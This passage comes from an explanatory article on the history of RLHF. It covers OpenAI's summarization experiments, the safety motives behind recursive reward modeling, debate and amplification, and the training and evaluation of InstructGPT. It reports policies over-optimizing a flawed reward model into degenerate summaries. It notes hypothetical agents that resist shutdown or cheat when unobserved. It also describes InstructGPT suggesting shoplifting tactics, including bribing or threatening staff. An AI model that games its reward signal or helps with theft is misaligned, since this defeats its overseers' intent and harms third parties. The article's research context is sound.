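| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Reddit posts made the model slightly worse than the base model at summarizing news, whereas training with human feedback on Reddit summaries made it clearly better. The feedback-trained model came close to a model trained on news summaries, though its summaries were little more than half as long. OpenAI reported that, after a correction for length, its summaries rated above the human-written references. This correction is less reliable than the one for Reddit, because the two sets of summaries hardly overlap in length and the estimate has to extrapolate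 beyond the data.

The best summary in the table is again the opening of the article. This time the researchers read the labelers' explanations to check whether they were taking a shortcut, and decided that they were not. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the human-written reference summary. Thirteen of those references left out a key point, and ten contained information not in the article. The references were "highlights" from the news sites, which assume that the reader has seen the headline. Copying did well partly because the references were poor, which is also a problem for any model trained to imitate them.

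### What the reward model measured

The usual automatic measure of summaries was ROUGE, which counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. For summaries by a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, ROUGE matched labelers' choices about 57% of the time. For summaries by the models trained on human feedback, that fell to about 50%, the level of chance, while the reward model still matched labelers' choices 62% of the time.

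Stiennon and colleagues also tested the reward model on pairs of summaries in which one was deliberately better. When they swapped people's roles in a summary, so that it attributed actions to the wrong person, the larger reward model preferred the correct version 97% of the time. It was less reliable when the improved summary was shorter than the original. People preferred the shorter version about 76% of the time, and the reward model less than two-thirds of the time.

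The smaller reward model had a stranger weakness, a bias toward irrelevant requests for advice. The researchers took summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added the question "What should I do?" The model scored the version with the question higher in about two-thirds of cases. Most of its training posts came from forums where people ask for advice, so a request for help had usually been a sign of a good summary.

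### Pushing the reward too far

These flaws make over-optimization possible. To find out how far they could optimize against the reward model before the summaries got worse, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the smaller reward model, varying only β, the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

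The researchers measured each policy's distance from the SFT model by the KL divergence, the average of the logarithm that the penalty multiplies by β. The distance was 3.8 with β at 0.10, 9.4 at 0.07, and 19 at 0.05. For a summary of 48 tokens, the longest allowed, a distance of 19 means a typical token is about 1.5 times as probable as it was under the SFT model. The most extreme policy whose summaries the researchers published had a distance of 250, which means a typical token was about 180 times as probable.

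At first, the summaries improved as their predicted reward rose. OpenAI found that quality peaked at about the predicted reward that only 1% of human-written summaries exceeded. Past that point, labelers liked the summaries less even as the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries people liked less.

One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The over-optimized summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with an obscene demand for change and the word "pls". Most of the published examples end nearly the same way, often with "pls halp", whether they concern a landlord, a roommate or a job. The summaries still convey roughly what each post is about. Their endings clearly resemble the added "What should I do?", but the researchers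 did not test whether the same flaw caused both.

The peak is roughly where one would expect the reward model to lack evidence. Its training data included many summaries like those Reddit users wrote, but few or none that deserved a higher score than the best of those. The predicted reward does not show when the policy has passed this point, so the researchers could find it only by asking people to judge new summaries. Optimizing for ROUGE also improved summaries only up to a point, but the peak came sooner and the best summaries were considerably worse. Later researchers looked for general laws behind such curves.

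### What it cost, and who could repeat it

Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, or one graphics processor running for most of a year. Collecting the human comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. An Atari agent in 2017 had needed about one day on one processor and five hours of human time. OpenAI argued that the method was still economical, because a small model trained with human feedback could beat a much larger one trained without it.

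Reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, saw the scale of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) as both its main contribution and its main drawback. In the published reviews, one reviewer wrote that the paper "essentially presents nothing 'novel'" in its technique, but called the resulting system extremely strong. The reviewer also noted that many researchers could not afford to build it.

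Others who tried the method had mixed results. In *GPT 2 preference learning*, the writer Gwern applied the 2019 version to music written as text. Gwern preferred the trained model's samples in only 93 of 210 blind comparisons, and suspected that there had been too few ratings. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) had more success rebuilding the 2020 version from scratch with openly available models. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, they documented more than 20 details that affect the outcome and found that larger models again gained more. Their models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model, as judged by another language model, GPT-3.5, rather than by people.

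### Was it the preferences or the reinforcement learning?

Soon after the 2020 paper appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *on learning to summarize* that the paper combined two almost unrelated ideas. One was to collect people's judgments of a model's outputs and use them to improve the model. The other was to use reinforcement learning to maximize a score for a whole text, whatever the source of that score. The combination's success did not show that both ideas were necessary.

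If a model calls Paris the capital of Canada, a person could mark the one wrong word. Training could then make that word less probable in that context, without relying on a reward model to identify the mistake from a verdict on the whole text. Marking words works well for factual slips but less well for coverage, where feedback helped most, because a summary that leaves out the main point may contain no wrong words.

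The paper has some evidence on whether reinforcement learning was necessary. Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-N, a method without reinforcement learning in which the SFT model generates N summaries and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. When best-of-N and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, although the PPO policy had moved further from the SFT model. But best-of-N has to generate N summaries for each one it returns. On this evidence, the comparisons and the reward model accounted for most of the improvement, and reinforcement learning reduced the computation needed to produce each summary.

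Another objection is that the comparison with the SFT models was uneven. The SFT models had learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote quickly and for free, while the feedback models started from the same summaries and then also benefited from thousands of hours of carefully managed labor. As nostalgebraist pointed out, it would be strange if people did not prefer a model trained on what they like. To isolate the value of comparisons, the researchers would have had to pay the same labelers to spend the same number of hours writing good summaries, then train a model to imitate those summaries.

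Stiennon and colleagues conceded that a fair comparison would have required spending similar labeler time on demonstrations, which they left out because it was "prohibitively expensive". Their famous result is that a small model trained with expensive feedback beat a large one trained on free examples, which does not establish that comparisons are a better use of labelers' time than demonstrations. They expected comparisons to have the advantage on tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or a long time to produce. They also acknowledged that the method can train a model towards a standard but cannot determine what the standard should be. They thought that researchers should not set it alone for tasks on which people disagree about good behavior.

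Later experiments made part of the missing comparison between demonstrations and preferences. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), another OpenAI project, labelers made comparisons nearly three times as fast as they wrote demonstrations, and the advantage of reinforcement learning was clearer when the researchers counted hours of human work instead of labels. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) examines how to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of data. Under most assumptions about cost, buying some demonstrations first and then spending more on preferences worked best. The annotator in that study was the language model GPT-4o, whose demonstrations cost about twice as much as its preferences, and the best division shifted when the researchers assumed other prices.

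## What the originators said the method was for, 2017 to 2020

OpenAI presented its 2020 experiments in summarizing Reddit posts as safety work, although a poor summary of such a post is not dangerous. The papers and announcements that the researchers published between 2017 and 2021 make the connection clearer. Some of their reasons for training AI on human judgments concerned controlling future systems, and others concerned making present ones useful or cheap to train. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, gave a fuller explanation in 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared and when some people in AI safety were arguing that research like his had done more harm than good.

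### One paper and two announcements

The 2017 method addresses two problems that safety researchers had listed a year earlier. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and colleagues (2016) grouped possible machine learning accidents by cause. A system may have the wrong objective, like the boat that circled a lagoon collecting points. Its objective may be "too expensive to evaluate frequently", as when a person has to judge every attempt. Or it may do damage while it is still learning. A reward model helps with the first two problems. Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on both the list and the 2017 paper.

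Christiano and colleagues nevertheless began the 2017 paper with usefulness. Reinforcement learning had done well on problems with a clear reward, they wrote, and removing the need for one "would greatly expand the possible impact of deep RL". They turned to danger in the next paragraph, where they linked the goal specification problem to "recent concerns about misalignment", citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others. A way to communicate people's real objectives would be "a significant step towards addressing these concerns". They then set four requirements for a solution. It should

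1. work for tasks in which people can recognize the desired behavior but not necessarily demonstrate it,
2. let people who are not experts teach the agent,
3. scale to large problems, and
4. use people's feedback economically.

A company with no interest in safety could have made the same list, and the word "safety" does not appear in the paper's main text. Christiano and colleagues return to both themes in the conclusion, where they call their result "a step towards practical applications of deep RL" and hope that in the long run powerful systems will serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals".

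The announcements reverse the emphasis and put safety first. OpenAI opened its post of June 13, 2017 with the danger of badly written goals, and mentioned plans for more work with DeepMind on "long-term AI safety". It closed by describing the project as typical of its safety team's work and inviting readers to apply for jobs there. In DeepMind's post, published a day earlier, Leike and colleagues started from the need to develop AI responsibly, and asked how people can tell a system what they want and, "importantly", what they don't want. They also called people's ability to correct bad behavior during training "a crucial part of any safety system".

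The difference probably reflects the intended readers more than any disagreement among the researchers. All three people who wrote DeepMind's post, and two of the three who wrote OpenAI's, also co-wrote the paper. The paper had to convince machine learning specialists that the method worked, while the posts explained to the public and possible recruits why it mattered. The researchers also raised misalignment on the first page of the paper, so the safety motive was more than publicity. But their experiments measured task performance and how much human feedback was needed, and did not test whether agents trained this way were any safer than others.

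### A research program for stronger systems

Leike, Krueger and colleagues gave the fullest statement of the safety case in November 2018, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which proposed building a research program on the method. They asked how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions", and called this the agent alignment problem. Their answer, reward modeling, extended the 2017 method to kinds of feedback other than comparisons. They too began with usefulness, pointing out that games come with a score but answering emails, writing software and running a business do not.

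The proposal rests on two assumptions. The first is that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, as networks had learned to tell cats from dogs without a formal definition of either. The second is that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it, which would let people train an agent to do things they could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues conceded that the second assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be no easier than finding it. Asking for an explanation as well solves this problem, because an explanation is typically easier to check than to produce.

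Safety researchers had described many ways an agent's incentives could go wrong. The agent might resist being switched off, cause side effects, or cheat when nobody was watching. Leike and colleagues wanted reward modeling to be "a one-stop solution for this entire class of safety problems". To show that this was possible in principle, they considered the set of all possible records of an agent's observations and actions that avoid these problems. A reward function that gives reward only when the agent's record is in this set makes good behavior the best strategy, so a suitable reward function exists if good behavior is possible at all.

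They acknowledged that this is a low bar. The argument doesn't show that a network could learn such a function from an affordable amount of feedback, or that an agent trained on it would find the best strategy. They were unsure whether anyone could stop agents from exploiting errors in the reward model, and called this "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

Human judgment is another limit. People who cannot tell whether a robot hand has grasped an object will struggle even more to evaluate a corporate computer network or the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem. For such tasks, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which people first train an agent on a task they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge the work of a more capable agent, which helps them judge the next.

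Their example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgment would take too long, so helper agents summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The person uses this information to judge the novel. Most educated people could do the helpers' tasks themselves, so they can judge whether the helpers do them well.

Leike and colleagues compared this to a mathematical proof by induction. If the first agent is aligned, and each aligned agent enables people to align the next, then every agent in the series is aligned. The argument works only if small mistakes do not grow from one step to the next, which they left as an open question.

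Two other proposals from 2018 had the same purpose. In iterated amplification, which Christiano developed with Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, people break a hard question into easier ones, AI systems answer those, and a model learns from the combined result. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving developed with Christiano and Amodei, two AI systems argue over a question and a person decides which gave more true and useful information. Debate depends on the truth being easier to argue for than a lie. The three ideas overlapped a good deal. When Vika (2018) announced the reward modeling paper on the forum LessWrong in *New safety research agenda*, Wei Dai asked in a comment whether it was a subset of Christiano's agenda. Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification.

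They also gave a new reason for keeping costs low. Training aligned agents "should not face drawbacks in cost and performance" compared with training other agents, because developers would otherwise have an incentive to build unaligned ones. A safety technique that meets this requirement will also appeal to a company that cares only about its product.

Leike and colleagues warned readers not to take their paper for "a plan that, when executed, achieves agent alignment". They considered one agent serving one user, and set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. That question arises for a chatbot with millions of users.

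### Why the work moved to language

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that learning rewards for language was "a key to making RL practical and safe for real-world tasks". They give separate reasons for "practical" and "safe" in their conclusion.

On the practical side, imitating human text is not enough to correct the mistakes a model makes when it writes on its own, and rewarding it for scoring well on a formula such as ROUGE can make its writing worse. Ziegler and colleagues singled out dialogue as needing human feedback because it is hard to "define the goal of a dialogue without the human participant". In a long conversation, a model trained only to imitate examples also has more chances to drift into situations unlike those examples.

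The safety proposals of amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all require people and AI systems to exchange complicated ideas in words. An agent that only plays Atari games cannot explain its reasons or divide a question into parts. Ziegler and colleagues thought the language models of 2019 were unlikely to be ready for the full schemes, and described their own experiments as a step toward them. OpenAI gave a simpler example in its announcement. When the feedback is about language, developers can train a model on "important criteria like 'don't lie'", which have no equivalent in a driving game.

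In the 2019 argument, conversation was therefore both a useful task for which nobody could write a reward function and the way people would supervise more capable systems.

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that "longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems" partly motivated their 2020 work on summarization. When a summarizer makes something up, the mistake does little harm, and a reader can catch it by checking the post it summarizes. The researchers expected AI's mistakes to become more dangerous and harder to notice as people gave it more important tasks. OpenAI described the project as part of its "work on safety", but said the immediate aim was to find out whether human feedback could "improve performance on useful tasks".

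In their broader impact statement, Stiennon and colleagues treated alignment as covering both everyday faults in commercial software and the dangers of future AI. Their near-term example was YouTube, whose recommendations can promote click-bait because the system optimizes a simple measure that only roughly matches what its designers intended. Learning from human preferences might soon correct this. For the longer term, they suggested that a car that imitates human drivers may be much less safe than one that optimizes for how people would prefer it to drive.

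### Book summaries as a test of oversight

OpenAI's next summarization project returned to the longer-term aim. *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as a test of "scalable alignment techniques", which have to work even when people find a model's output difficult or slow to evaluate. Books are a good test because few labelers have time to read one before every judgment.

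*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* names iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling as its direct inspiration. A program cuts the book into passages, and a GPT-3 model trained on human feedback summarizes each one. The program then joins about a dozen summaries at a time for the model to summarize again, until one summary covers the whole book. At every level, a labeler compares a summary only with the shorter text it was made from, so nobody has to read the book. The researchers estimated that each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much if labelers had to read the whole book. Readers who doubt a statement in the final summary can often trace it back through the levels to the original passage.

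The model's summaries were as good as human-written ones for only about 5% of books, and they often left out important details or missed the wider context. The test was simpler than the 2018 proposals because a fixed program divided up the work and every subtask was the same kind of summary. It remained unclear whether people could divide other tasks as neatly.

The project also ran into a version of the problem that Leike and colleagues had left open. Each round of training changed the lower-level summaries, so the model had to write higher-level summaries from text unlike what it had trained on. The effect was worst near the top. The researchers did not measure how much harm it did, but they generally found that more training on the original passages led to better summaries one level up.

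One could also read the project as ordinary work on capabilities, since the model could process only 2,048 tokens at once and splitting the text let it handle books of any length. The method fits both readings, because short passages make the task easier for both the model and the labeler. But the researchers defined their problem as tasks that people struggle to evaluate and designed the labelers' work around that problem, which suggests that oversight was the main purpose.

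### What Christiano recalled in 2023

In a later account connecting these projects, Christiano recalled that by 2015 he believed the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate what a system did, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and to train it towards actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into difficulties and perhaps fail completely, because consequences are hard to judge and a capable system might behave well until it was too late to correct it.

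Christiano hoped that techniques such as amplification would deal with these difficulties. But these techniques all depended on training with expensive human judgments, which most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017, and many people in AI safety, thought impractical. They therefore took little interest in what might go wrong once such training worked. By this account, he developed RLHF to remove that objection, and to enable and encourage others to work on the deeper problems.

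The work took much longer than he planned. He joined OpenAI full-time in 2017 and at first considered using feedback generated by a program, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from people would be more convincing. He meant to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and an early prototype of amplification around the end of that year. A mid-2017 trial with an older type of language model did not look promising enough to expand.

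Irving joined OpenAI around the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate, and was even more convinced than Christiano that language was the most important domain. In 2018 he started a larger team, which completed the experiments published in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. He recalled that the team polished the method in its next paper, on summarization, until it seemed ready for production. Some members then began applying the results in production under Ryan Lowe, and that effort became a separate team. Others turned to tasks where people needed help from AI systems. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical work, and Leike, who had led the 2018 paper at DeepMind, took over.

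Christiano was defending his own work when he recalled this, but documents from the time support much of it. The 2017 paper calls using human feedback directly as the reward "prohibitively expensive". The 2018 and 2019 papers name the more ambitious schemes that RLHF was supposed to make possible. The 2017 paper and its two announcements do not mention such schemes, so only his recollection supports the connection for that first project. Christiano also admitted a large misjudgment, having expected debate and the division of tasks to start giving interesting results with models roughly a hundred times smaller than turned out to be necessary.

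His remark about production goes further than anything in the 2020 paper. Stiennon and colleagues recommended thoroughly studying their models' potential harms "before deploying them in user-facing applications", because the models had learned from Reddit posts that were sometimes offensive or biased. The two statements are compatible, since a training method can be ready for use even when a particular model is not.

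### How well "safety proposal" fits

The researchers gave four kinds of reasons for the method: specifying goals, preparing to oversee stronger systems, near-term usefulness and low cost. The difficulty of specifying goals appears in all the papers from 2017 to 2020. It matters for both safety and usefulness, because a robot that exploits a faulty reward is a small example of misalignment and also a bad product.

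The reason most specific to safety is preparing to oversee stronger systems. A company that only wanted better summaries in 2019 would not have needed to discuss debate or amplification. This reason first appeared in published arguments for RLHF in 2018 and was the main one for the book project in 2021.

The 2017 paper's case for the method included near-term usefulness from the first paragraph, as a hope that reinforcement learning could be applied to more tasks. By 2020 the researchers could measure that usefulness by whether people preferred the summaries produced with the method.

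The argument about cost changed more than the others. In 2017 the aim was to save time for the people giving feedback. A year later, Leike and colleagues wanted aligned systems to be no more expensive than their competitors. In 2020, OpenAI made something close to a business case, though in a post about safety research. It observed that human feedback was "more cost-effective than simply scaling up" when the aim was a high-quality model for a specific task.

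"Safety proposal" is a fair description of why the originators pursued RLHF, which they saw as a first component of a safety program. Safety teams at both companies did the original work, the researchers explained it in terms of misalignment several years before there was a product to promote, and they kept working on the harder problem of oversight. The phrase leaves out that they also argued from the beginning that the method would be useful. Nor does it mean that they expected RLHF by itself to make advanced AI safe. Leike and colleagues explicitly declined to promise that, and Christiano later wrote that he had expected the simple version to need repair.

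None of these papers and posts foresaw a consumer product like ChatGPT. Leike and colleagues came closest in 2018, when they suggested that alignment research could help with "future bottlenecks to the deployment of ML systems". They considered personal assistants as one application, but mentioned them mainly as a source of risk, since "there are emails that a personal assistant should never write". Ziegler and colleagues discussed dialogue as a research problem. Stiennon and colleagues listed it as a possible use, along with translation, question answering, speech synthesis and music. They also warned that "malicious actors" could use human feedback to train a model that manipulates people's beliefs or makes them dependent on the technology, but they did not discuss whether a company could produce similar effects by trying to please its users.

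## How InstructGPT was trained and tested

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API, which let customers' software send text to the model and receive a continuation. Customers often wanted the model to carry out an instruction, but GPT-3 often continued the text of the instruction instead. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced more requests of the same kind, starting with one about the theory of gravity. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gave this example when it announced InstructGPT in January 2022. InstructGPT was GPT-3 after training with human feedback, in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

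*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described GPT-3 as misaligned because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following instructions "helpfully and safely". This is the same goal specification problem as in the boat race, except that the objective was next-token prediction instead of points.

The project also had a practical origin. In a talk reported in *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, recalled that the team had been studying human feedback purely as research. With OpenAI about to launch the API, a colleague suggested making the models easier to use. Getting the original models to work reliably enough for commercial use took "a surprising amount of work" and was sometimes impossible.

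### Where the prompts came from

Customers seldom sent instructions to GPT-3, so labelers wrote the first ones used for training. Some were arbitrary tasks, some came with several solved examples, and some were based on uses that people had described when applying for API access. OpenAI trained a first model on demonstrations for these instructions and released it to customers in January 2021. The prompts that customers sent to this model supplied much of the later data.

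The researchers used only prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified customers that it might train on what they typed. The researchers removed personal information and took at most about 200 prompts from each customer.

| Training stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
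| Ranking | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

Customers wrote most of the prompts overall but only about a ninth of those with demonstrations, so what they wanted from the model influenced training mainly in the two later stages. The first row also contains fewer different tasks than prompts, because the researchers made several prompts out of one instruction by pairing it with different solved examples.

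Labelers sorted the customers' ranking prompts by use. Writing new text, such as stories and advertisements, accounted for 46%, open questions for 12%, brainstorming for 11% and chat for 8%. More than 96% of the data was in English.

### The three steps

The method followed OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries but covered almost any written task. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train GPT-3 on the labelers' demonstrations, going through them 16 times. Passes after the first made the models worse at predicting demonstrations they had not seen, but people rated the models' answers more highly. The researchers therefore chose the final SFT models by their scores from the reward model.

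The second step was to train that reward model. A labeler saw between four and nine answers to a prompt and ranked them from best to worst. If the order is A, B, C, D, the ranking contains six comparisons: A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. Nine answers yield 36 comparisons. For one prompt with K answers, the loss is

loss = −(1 / N) × the sum over all pairs of ln σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer))

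Here r is the reward model's score for an answer to this prompt, and N is the number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2. The function σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) turns the difference d between two scores into a probability. It is the Bradley-Terry formula in another form.

Suppose the reward model gives A, B, C and D scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.5. The gap between A and B is 0.8, σ(0.8) is 0.69, and the loss is −ln(0.69), or 0.37. The model has B and C in the wrong order, so their gap is −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38 and a loss of 0.97, the largest of the six pairs. The average loss over all six is 0.44. Training adjusts all four scores to reduce this average, and the misordered pair of B and C affects the adjustment more than any other pair.

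Dividing by N stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The researchers also processed all the comparisons from each prompt together. When they shuffled the comparisons into one large pool, the same answer appeared in several pairs, and the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data.

The researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train all three sizes of InstructGPT, including the 175-billion-parameter version, because larger reward models required a lot of compute and were sometimes unstable in training. Since only differences between scores affect the reward model's loss, they shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

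In the third step, the model received a customer's prompt, wrote an answer and got a score, and PPO adjusted it to maximize

E[ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ ln π(z) ]

E stands for an average, x is a prompt and y is the model's answer. π(y | x) is the probability of that answer under the model being trained, and π₀(y | x) is its probability under the supervised model that training started from. In the last term, z is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data.

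The first term, r(x, y), pushes the model towards answers that labelers would rank highly. The second is the KL penalty, which limits over-optimization. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so an answer that has become a thousand times as probable as it was at the start loses only 0.14 points (0.02 × ln 1000). People rated the answers poorly both with no penalty and with β at 2. The third term is ordinary next-token prediction, which uses neither labelers nor the reward model. They added it to preserve what GPT-3 had learned in pretraining, and set its weight, γ, to 27.8.

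Each run produced 256,000 answers, about eight for every prompt. The researchers could then repeat the last two steps using labelers' rankings of the new model's answers, but most of the comparisons they used were between answers from supervised models.

### About forty labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Because customers' prompts could touch on sensitive subjects, the researchers looked for people who would notice harmful text. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and the researchers checked how often these choices matched their own. Candidates also answered some sensitive prompts, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. The rough thresholds were 75% agreement and a grade of 6. For legal reasons OpenAI could not select people by demographic group, so it asked candidates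 to name the topics and cultural groups for which they could recognize sensitive speech.

Nineteen labelers answered a survey about themselves. Most were under 35, nearly all had a university degree, and the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, followed by Americans. Most agreed that their pay was fair. Ouyang and colleagues did not disclose the amount in their paper at the NeurIPS conference. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, later reported that contractors who trained OpenAI's systems earned at least $15 an hour, without benefits. It named Alexej Savreux, one of the labelers thanked in the paper.

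Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, the same rate as the researchers in the 2020 summarization project. That is respectable for such varied tasks, though the screening had favored people who agreed with InstructGPT's researchers. Because of cost, most comparisons went to only one labeler, so the training data seldom showed where people disagreed.

The researchers ran two tests to check whether the models had merely learned the tastes of these 40 people. They hired other labelers from the same two sources, without screening them or using their judgments in training. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of people in their training groups 72% of the time and those of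 people in the remaining group 70% of the time.

These results partly address the objection to letting the same labelers train and judge a model. But both sets of labelers had to guess what the customer had wanted, because they saw the prompt without knowing where the answer would appear or who would read it.

OpenAI had to decide whose preferences its commercial model should follow. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had trained it on the preferences of the labelers, the researchers who wrote the labelers' instructions, and API customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards the company's networks. The researchers did not claim that these were the right people. They also noted that customers' interests may conflict with those of their users. For example, a customer may want a model that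 keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which those people may not want.

### Helpful first in training, harmless first in testing

The researchers told labelers that an answer should be helpful to the user, truthful, and harmless. These qualities can conflict, most obviously when a user asks for something dangerous. The researchers told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases during the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about".

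The reward model learned from rankings that put helpfulness first, whereas the final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers did not prioritize harmlessness in training because the model would then have to refuse some requests, and they had not worked out which. A request for abusive text might be harmful in a chatbot but useful to someone building a filter for abuse. The model might also learn to refuse innocent requests. The researchers left refusals for later work.

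Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 responded with a list of similar questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT suggested taking small items from poorly watched corners of the store, switching bar codes, and bribing or threatening an employee. Making GPT-3 better at doing what users ask had also made it easier to misuse. Ouyang and colleagues thought that following harmful instructions was perhaps the greatest limitation of their models.

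For most customers, the conflict between following the user's request and avoiding possible harm to others rarely arose, since only 7% of the ranking prompts had sensitive content. But on those prompts, OpenAI had trained the model to put the request first, even though it presented the project as alignment research.

Other instructions had unintended effects. The researchers had asked labelers to favor answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspected that this taught InstructGPT to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then discussed the cannonball's size, weight and density. InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises, probably because few training prompts contained them. For example, it offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

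### Invented facts and common misconceptions

Ouyang and colleagues wanted an honest model. Honesty depends on whether a statement matches what the speaker believes, and they had no way to find out what a model believes, so they measured whether its statements were true.

One measure was how often the models invented information in closed tasks, such as summarizing a document, where everything in the answer should come from the text supplied. GPT-3 did so in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. The results table in OpenAI's announcement gives 17% for InstructGPT and 8% for the supervised models, which had only learned to imitate labelers' demonstrations. Training on demonstrations had therefore cut invention by four-fifths, but the models that then went through reinforcement learning invented facts about twice as often as the supervised models. Labelers still preferred the reinforcement-trained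 models overall. Length may be part of the explanation, because a short answer has less room for invention, and the researchers suspected that the supervised model's answers in another test were very short.

The other measure was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Answers had to be true and informative, because a model could avoid all errors by never answering. Human evaluators found small but significant improvements over GPT-3 in the models trained with reinforcement learning, except for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

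In the first version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3. In the conference version, they wrote only "more often". They also thanked Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the creators of TruthfulQA, for pointing out that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains. The doubling is therefore best treated as an upper estimate.

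### Toxicity and bias

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave the models the beginnings of 5,000 sentences, many already offensive, and scored the continuations with a program called Perspective. They ran the test without an instruction, with one to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with one to be as biased and offensive as possible. These are the largest models' average scores, where lower is better.

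| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

Ouyang and colleagues summarized the middle row as about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, counting outputs instead of averaging scores. Without an instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when told to be offensive it was much more toxic. It had learned to follow instructions about tone in either direction. The supervised model was the least toxic in the human evaluation of this test, but people liked its continuations least.

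InstructGPT showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on the two tests of bias. Each test consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". An unbiased model should find both equally likely, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, while a model that is certain of one version gets 0. On the CrowS-Pairs test, both models scored 0.41. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT scored 0.24 and GPT-3 scored 0.36, and the lower score counts as more bias. But entropy measures only how strongly a model prefers one sentence, not whether that sentence is the stereotyped one. The researchers saw no clear pattern in the preferences and concluded that the instructed models were simply more certain of their choices.

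Labelers also recorded whether answers to customers' prompts contained sexual or violent content, encouraged abuse or denigrated a protected group. All the models gave such answers too rarely to show a difference between them. Early in the project, the researchers had asked labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because labelers had to speculate about how a customer would use the answer. They asked instead whether the answer would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. By OpenAI's figures, 81% of GPT-3's answers were acceptable on that measure, compared with 88% of the supervised models' and 90% of InstructGPT's.

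InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in French or answered questions about computer code, although its training had included very little of either. When asked in Swedish for a story about a frog, it wrote the story in English but twice called the frog a "groda", the Swedish word. Andresen reports that Ouyang suspected this flexibility came from the variety of customers' uses. Such flexibility would matter for safety because people cannot supervise a model on every task, but the evidence is a set of selected examples, not a measurement of how often the model succeeds.

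### The alignment tax and its remedy

Training on customers' tasks made the models worse at some other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss of performance in exchange for better behavior an alignment tax. Like Leike and colleagues in 2018, they worried that it would discourage people from using aligned models. OpenAI likewise said its own methods were "less likely to be adopted in practice" if they made models worse at tasks people care about.

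The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models on four public benchmarks, with a few solved examples in each prompt. Higher is better.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF without pretraining data | InstructGPT |
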